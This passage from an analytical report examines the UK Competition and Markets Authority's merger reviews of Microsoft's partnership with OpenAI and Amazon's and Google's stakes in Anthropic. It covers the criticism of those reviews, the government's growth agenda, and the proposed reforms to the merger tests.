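The published decision omits many of the most important details for commercial confidentiality, including the contents of Microsoft's internal strategy documents and how Microsoft used its contractual rights. Readers can see the CMA's conclusions but often cannot judge how close the evidence came to showing control.

#### OpenAI changes its position

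OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024 it gave a very different account, describing Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used these potential sources of influence. The published text omits OpenAI's exact words.

OpenAI had its own reasons to complain. It was planning a restructuring, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use this to increase its influence. OpenAI also wanted more freedom to buy compute elsewhere. Its new account could still be right, and the CMA found internal documents that supported parts of it. But both companies' submissions suited their interests, so the documents they had written before the inquiry were better evidence.

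On 21 January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, Microsoft announced looser terms with OpenAI. Microsoft would have the right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and OpenAI could buy from others whatever Microsoft did not provide. OpenAI could also build more capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only supplier of computing capacity for the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models.

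Six weeks later the CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The CMA gave particular weight to the recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. Its finding concerned the partnership as it stood in March 2025, so it did not settle whether Microsoft had been in control earlier, when it was still the exclusive supplier. The companies had changed the terms under review during the inquiry, which lasted almost 15 months.

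### The competition questions the CMA never reached

The CMA assessed competition only in the Inflection case, where it considered just the loss of a rival. It did not examine whether Microsoft had deprived other developers of scarce engineers, though it had identified skilled staff as an input that large companies might keep from their competitors.

The OpenAI case came closest to the danger the CMA had described in April 2024. The CMA was concerned that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which could weaken competing cloud providers and makers of office software. It also wanted to know how the partnership affected the market for AI compute, where OpenAI was potentially an important customer. The CMA found no change of control, so it did not go on to test these concerns. That would have meant establishing whether rivals could manage with other models, and whether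 Microsoft would gain more from restricting access to OpenAI's models than it lost in sales.

Similarly, in the Anthropic cases, nobody tested whether Amazon or Google could use its partnership to disadvantage other cloud companies, or whether Anthropic competed less hard against Google's models because Google was also its investor and supplier.

### How the partnerships have changed

When the CMA closed its OpenAI case, OpenAI was still planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose, and the CMA did not know what stake or rights Microsoft would receive. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the new company and had given up its right of first refusal on compute. A stake of that size usually indicates material influence, which Microsoft already had, but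 does not by itself show control.

Anthropic's ties to its two cloud partners have grown much larger since the CMA's reviews. By October 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, up from the $4 billion the CMA reviewed, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The CMA's reasoning in 2024 relied partly on Anthropic having a choice of suppliers and sales channels. Anthropic still has more than one cloud partner, but it now depends much more on cloud companies to reach customers.

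Anthropic's listing in November 2026 also showed how much of the company its partners own. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives Amazon's stake as 14.7% and Google's as 13.7%. Amazon's would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its remaining notes. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) puts the value of the two holdings at over $300 billion at the offer price. The listing also created new links, as a group of suppliers that included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares.

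These stakes give Amazon and Google little formal power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the partners' shares generally carry no votes, and that a company owned by the founders was expected to hold 50.1% of the voting power. If Amazon or Google has material influence over Anthropic, that influence is more likely to come from supplying compute, selling Anthropic's models and advising Anthropic's management than from votes.

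The CMA limited its findings on Mistral, Google and OpenAI to each partnership "in its current form", so it can look again if the terms change. But a larger investment would not count as a merger unless it gave the investor more control. Anthropic has grown so much that a deal is now more likely to meet the size tests, even with the higher turnover threshold. The CMA never decided whether Amazon already had material influence over Anthropic in 2024. If it did, the CMA may be too late to challenge that influence, as it was with Microsoft and OpenAI, and would have to show that Amazon had since gained more.

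## The objections that the CMA did too much, and that it did too little

The CMA ended its five reviews without banning any of the deals or imposing conditions on them. Technology companies and their advisers thought the CMA should never have begun most of the reviews. Campaigners against Big Tech thought it had backed down, and they suspected the government had pushed it to.

### Minority stakes and partnerships

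In April 2024 the CMA invited comments on Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection and on Amazon's deal with Anthropic. The companies replied in public. Microsoft said hiring talented people and buying a small stake in a start-up were common business practices that helped competition and were not mergers. Amazon pointed out that it had no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, and that Anthropic still ran its models on other companies' clouds. Anthropic said its investors and partners did not reduce its independence or its freedom to work with others.

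UK merger law also covers influence that an investor gains by means other than shares and board seats. The CMA agreed with Microsoft about Mistral but not about Inflection, and it never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, made a fuller case against the reviews. In its submission on Amazon and Anthropic, it argued that a partnership does not become a merger just because one partner invests in the other, since the money may simply allow a small company to do its part. Anthropic had not promised Amazon exclusivity, and Amazon was offering Anthropic's models alongside rival ones on Bedrock, its AI service for cloud customers. CCIA wanted a "bright line" between investors who gain influence and those who only hold a minority stake, so that large companies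 could back start-ups without fear of a merger review.

The CMA has never set such a threshold. A fixed threshold would be easier to apply, but companies could design their deals to stay just below it, and the CMA already suspected some of doing so.

CCIA's argument about the share of supply test was stronger. It doubted that Amazon's Titan models and Anthropic's Claude together came near 25% of the market by revenue, users or computing power, given that the CMA had counted more than 300 foundation models. Amazon might have more than 25% of public cloud services, but Anthropic sold none, so the deal added nothing to that share. The CMA, too, found no basis for a 25% share. But the number of models is poor evidence of a low share, since a few developers can have most of the customers however many models exist.

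### The warning about investors

CCIA also said that reviews would deter investors. Research it had commissioned put worldwide investment in generative AI at around $20 billion in 2023, and Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic equalled a fifth of that. CCIA argued that a delay would leave Anthropic short of money while its rivals moved ahead, that clearance might come too late, and that other start-ups would then find fewer willing backers.

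But Amazon made the last part of that investment in March 2024, before the CMA asked for comments, so the review did not delay it. The review did not deter Amazon either, since it later invested far more. The effect on lesser-known start-ups is harder to judge, because a backer who decides not to invest rarely announces it. CCIA thought the damage had probably begun but named no investment that had fallen through.

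### Whether merger control was the right tool

CCIA's broadest argument was that merger control could not prevent the future the CMA feared. If AI markets stay competitive, a company that buys into a successful developer and then raises prices will attract new rivals, so blocking the deal achieves little. If the markets tip towards one or two providers, the largest firms will reach that position through ordinary growth, and the CMA will have to regulate them whatever it does about partnerships. CCIA therefore preferred market-wide investigations and the new digital markets rules. The CMA had listed over 90 partnerships and could hardly review them all, so it risked picking winners through its choice of cases. CCIA also took the number as a good sign, because companies would not form so many partnerships if newcomers had no chance.

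This leaves out a market that could become either competitive or concentrated, depending on whether a few independent developers survive. Merger control can matter a great deal there, because it is hard to turn an ally back into a rival. CCIA was also confident that competition between cloud providers would restrain Amazon, citing a survey it had commissioned in which 71% of UK businesses used at least two providers. The CMA's cloud panel was later much more concerned about Amazon's market power.

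Cardell responded to such criticism by saying that the reviews would help businesses see which partnerships count as mergers, and that the CMA might not learn the terms of some deals without its merger powers. The CMA learned of Google's side letter with Anthropic during its Amazon inquiry, which supports her second point. But the FTC's staff obtained such terms for a study without opening a merger case, and a formal market study would have given the CMA similar powers to demand information.

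### Hiring, and a 15-month inquiry

How much clarity businesses got is debatable. Lawyers complained that the Inflection decision made ordinary hiring hard to assess. The CMA gave no number of employees at which recruitment becomes a merger, so a company that wants to hire eight people from a rival's team of ten cannot look up whether that would count as one.

The case was extreme, though. Hiring almost all of a company's staff by arrangement is very different from filling vacancies one at a time, and the CMA would still have to show that the deal met a size test.

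The complaint about delay is stronger. The CMA spent 15 months deciding whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and never assessed its effect on competition. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the CMA opened its formal merger inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day. Everything before that was preliminary work, which the legal deadline for phase 1 does not cover.

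Macfarlanes put the delay down partly to the large volume of internal documents. The companies had also changed their terms during the inquiry, possibly in response to it. Macfarlanes did find some guidance in the result, which it read as showing that examples of a start-up acting against its investor's interests are important evidence that the investor does not control it. OpenAI, for instance, had introduced ChatGPT features for Google's file storage service as well as Microsoft's.

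The CMA has since set itself faster targets, listed in the UK government's consultation paper *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026). It aims to finish the preliminary stage in 40 working days, down from an average of 65, and simple phase 1 cases in 25, down from 35. The OpenAI case was not simple, so these targets may do little to speed up a similar case.

### Foxglove and the charge of retreat

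Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns and brings legal cases against large technology companies, criticised the OpenAI decision as too lenient. Its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, said the CMA had sat on the case for over a year, then decided everything was fine within weeks of a former Amazon boss becoming its chair. She took this as a sign that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator, and feared that the companies would now take over the newest technology as they had the previous generation.

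The CMA found that Microsoft's influence fell short of control, so it had no power to judge the effect on competition.

Critics can make a better case from the partnership's history than from the date of the decision. The CMA opened its inquiry too late to challenge the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, and the companies loosened their terms before the CMA decided whether Microsoft had control.

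Other companies could learn from this to gain influence while a start-up is too small to attract attention, wait for the time limit to pass, and give up some of that influence if the regulator starts asking questions. In the CMA's defence, it could not reopen the 2019 deal, and the new terms let OpenAI buy more of its computing capacity elsewhere, which a regulator worried about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft might well have asked for.

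### The growth agenda and the new chair

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 made economic growth its main aim. In October the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told investors that he would make regulators, especially competition regulators, take growth as seriously as investors did. The next month Cardell launched the "4Ps", a programme to improve the pace, predictability, proportionality and process of the CMA's work. She also said she wanted to avoid a "chilling effect" on business.

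On 21 January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. According to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*, the chancellor removed Bokkerink for failing to share "the strategic direction that this government are taking". Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* describes the change as a clear message that the CMA had to do more for growth and investment.

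Most of the outcomes came before the new chair arrived, so his appointment cannot explain them. They include three of the four findings that a deal lay outside the CMA's powers, and the clearance of the Inflection deal. The CMA closed the Mistral case in May 2024, before Labour won the election. The Amazon decision also came before Starmer's speech to investors, although the Google decision followed it.

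The remaining case is OpenAI, which the CMA decided in March, six weeks after Gurr's appointment. Microsoft and OpenAI had announced looser terms on the day the government replaced Bokkerink, so the decision could reflect either the change of chair or the new terms. However, CMA officials, not the chair, make phase 1 merger decisions. Gurr's past at Amazon would also be an odd reason to favour Microsoft, since Amazon competes with Microsoft in cloud services and would have gained if the CMA had freed OpenAI to use other providers.

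None of this rules out political pressure, since de facto control is a matter of judgement and much of the evidence is unpublished. Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the finding, but added that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review when the government wanted investment. Officials wouldn't need a minister's instructions to see the advantage of avoiding one. But there is no direct evidence that politics changed the result.

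Politics more plausibly affected which cases the CMA took on afterwards. Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* notes that CMA interventions fell sharply in the year before January 2026. But the CMA kept challenging large technology companies, including through digital markets cases on Google, Apple and Microsoft.

### The plan to narrow the merger tests

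The government issued a formal "strategic steer" to the CMA on 15 May 2025, according to JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA's Competition Regime*. In the steer, the government tells the CMA that it can contribute to growth wherever it has discretion, with attention to the sectors that the government favours in its industrial strategy. The steer cannot change the legal tests for a merger, but it can affect which deals the CMA looks into, because UK companies do not generally have to notify their mergers and the CMA chooses which unnotified ones to call in.

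In January 2026 the government proposed to change the tests themselves, which it considered "too open". For the share of supply test, the CMA can now measure the companies' share by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or any other criterion it thinks appropriate. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* explains that the government would remove the open-ended option. The CMA would also have to base any finding of material influence on a closed list of factors, which Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* sets out:

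- shares or voting rights, alone if they pass a threshold or in combination with other factors;
- seats on the board, or the right to appoint directors;
- special voting rights, or vetoes over strategic decisions;
- access to confidential strategic information;
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

Many lawyers thought these lists too broad to make much difference. Slaughter and May's *Response to DBT consultation on refining the UK competition regime* says the changes only codify current practice. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* objects that they "do not go far enough". The CMA considered more sweeping changes unnecessary and potentially disruptive. In *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, McDonald, head of economics at the consumer group Which?, questioned the need for parts of the package, citing a lack of evidence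 for several of the proposals.

A more controversial proposal would have committees of the CMA's board, with some outside experts, decide phase 2 cases instead of independent panel members. The government argued that the people who answer to Parliament for the CMA should make its biggest decisions. But ministers had just shown that they could replace the board's chair over a difference about growth, and Norton Rose Fulbright reported concern that political considerations might influence decisions, or seem to. *Refining the UK's competition regime* (2026), by the industry group CCIA, warns that the change could increase confirmation bias because the board includes CMA staff and works closely with them. The change would not have affected the AI reviews, which all ended in phase 1, but it would matter if the CMA sent an AI partnership to phase 2.

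Starmer's government included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, its programme of new laws, on 13 May 2026, but has since left office. Ministers were still analysing the consultation responses at the end of October, according to the UK government's consultation page, *Refining our competition regime*. They do not appear to have introduced the bill. Another consultation, in July, covered cartels, abuse of dominance and damages claims but not the merger tests, according to Clifford Chance's summary, *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026).

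The new lists would probably have changed little for the five AI deals. The CMA could still have considered compute contracts, licences and large investments as commercial or financial arrangements. The list for material influence does not include an investor's expertise, which the CMA can currently consider because a start-up may defer to an investor that knows the industry. However, the CMA considered Google's expertise in the Anthropic case and still found no material influence.

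The Inflection case would have been the most vulnerable, because the CMA measured the companies' share by visits to chatbot websites. The CMA could have argued that visits measure quantity, but if that argument had failed, it might have lost its power to review the deal. The newer hybrid test would probably cover such a deal today, since it requires no overlap and Microsoft has a large share of several UK markets. It might also cover Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, but the CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon has material influence. The reform could make it harder to prove de facto control, as the CMA must in a case like OpenAI, because the government also wants a closed list of factors for that test.
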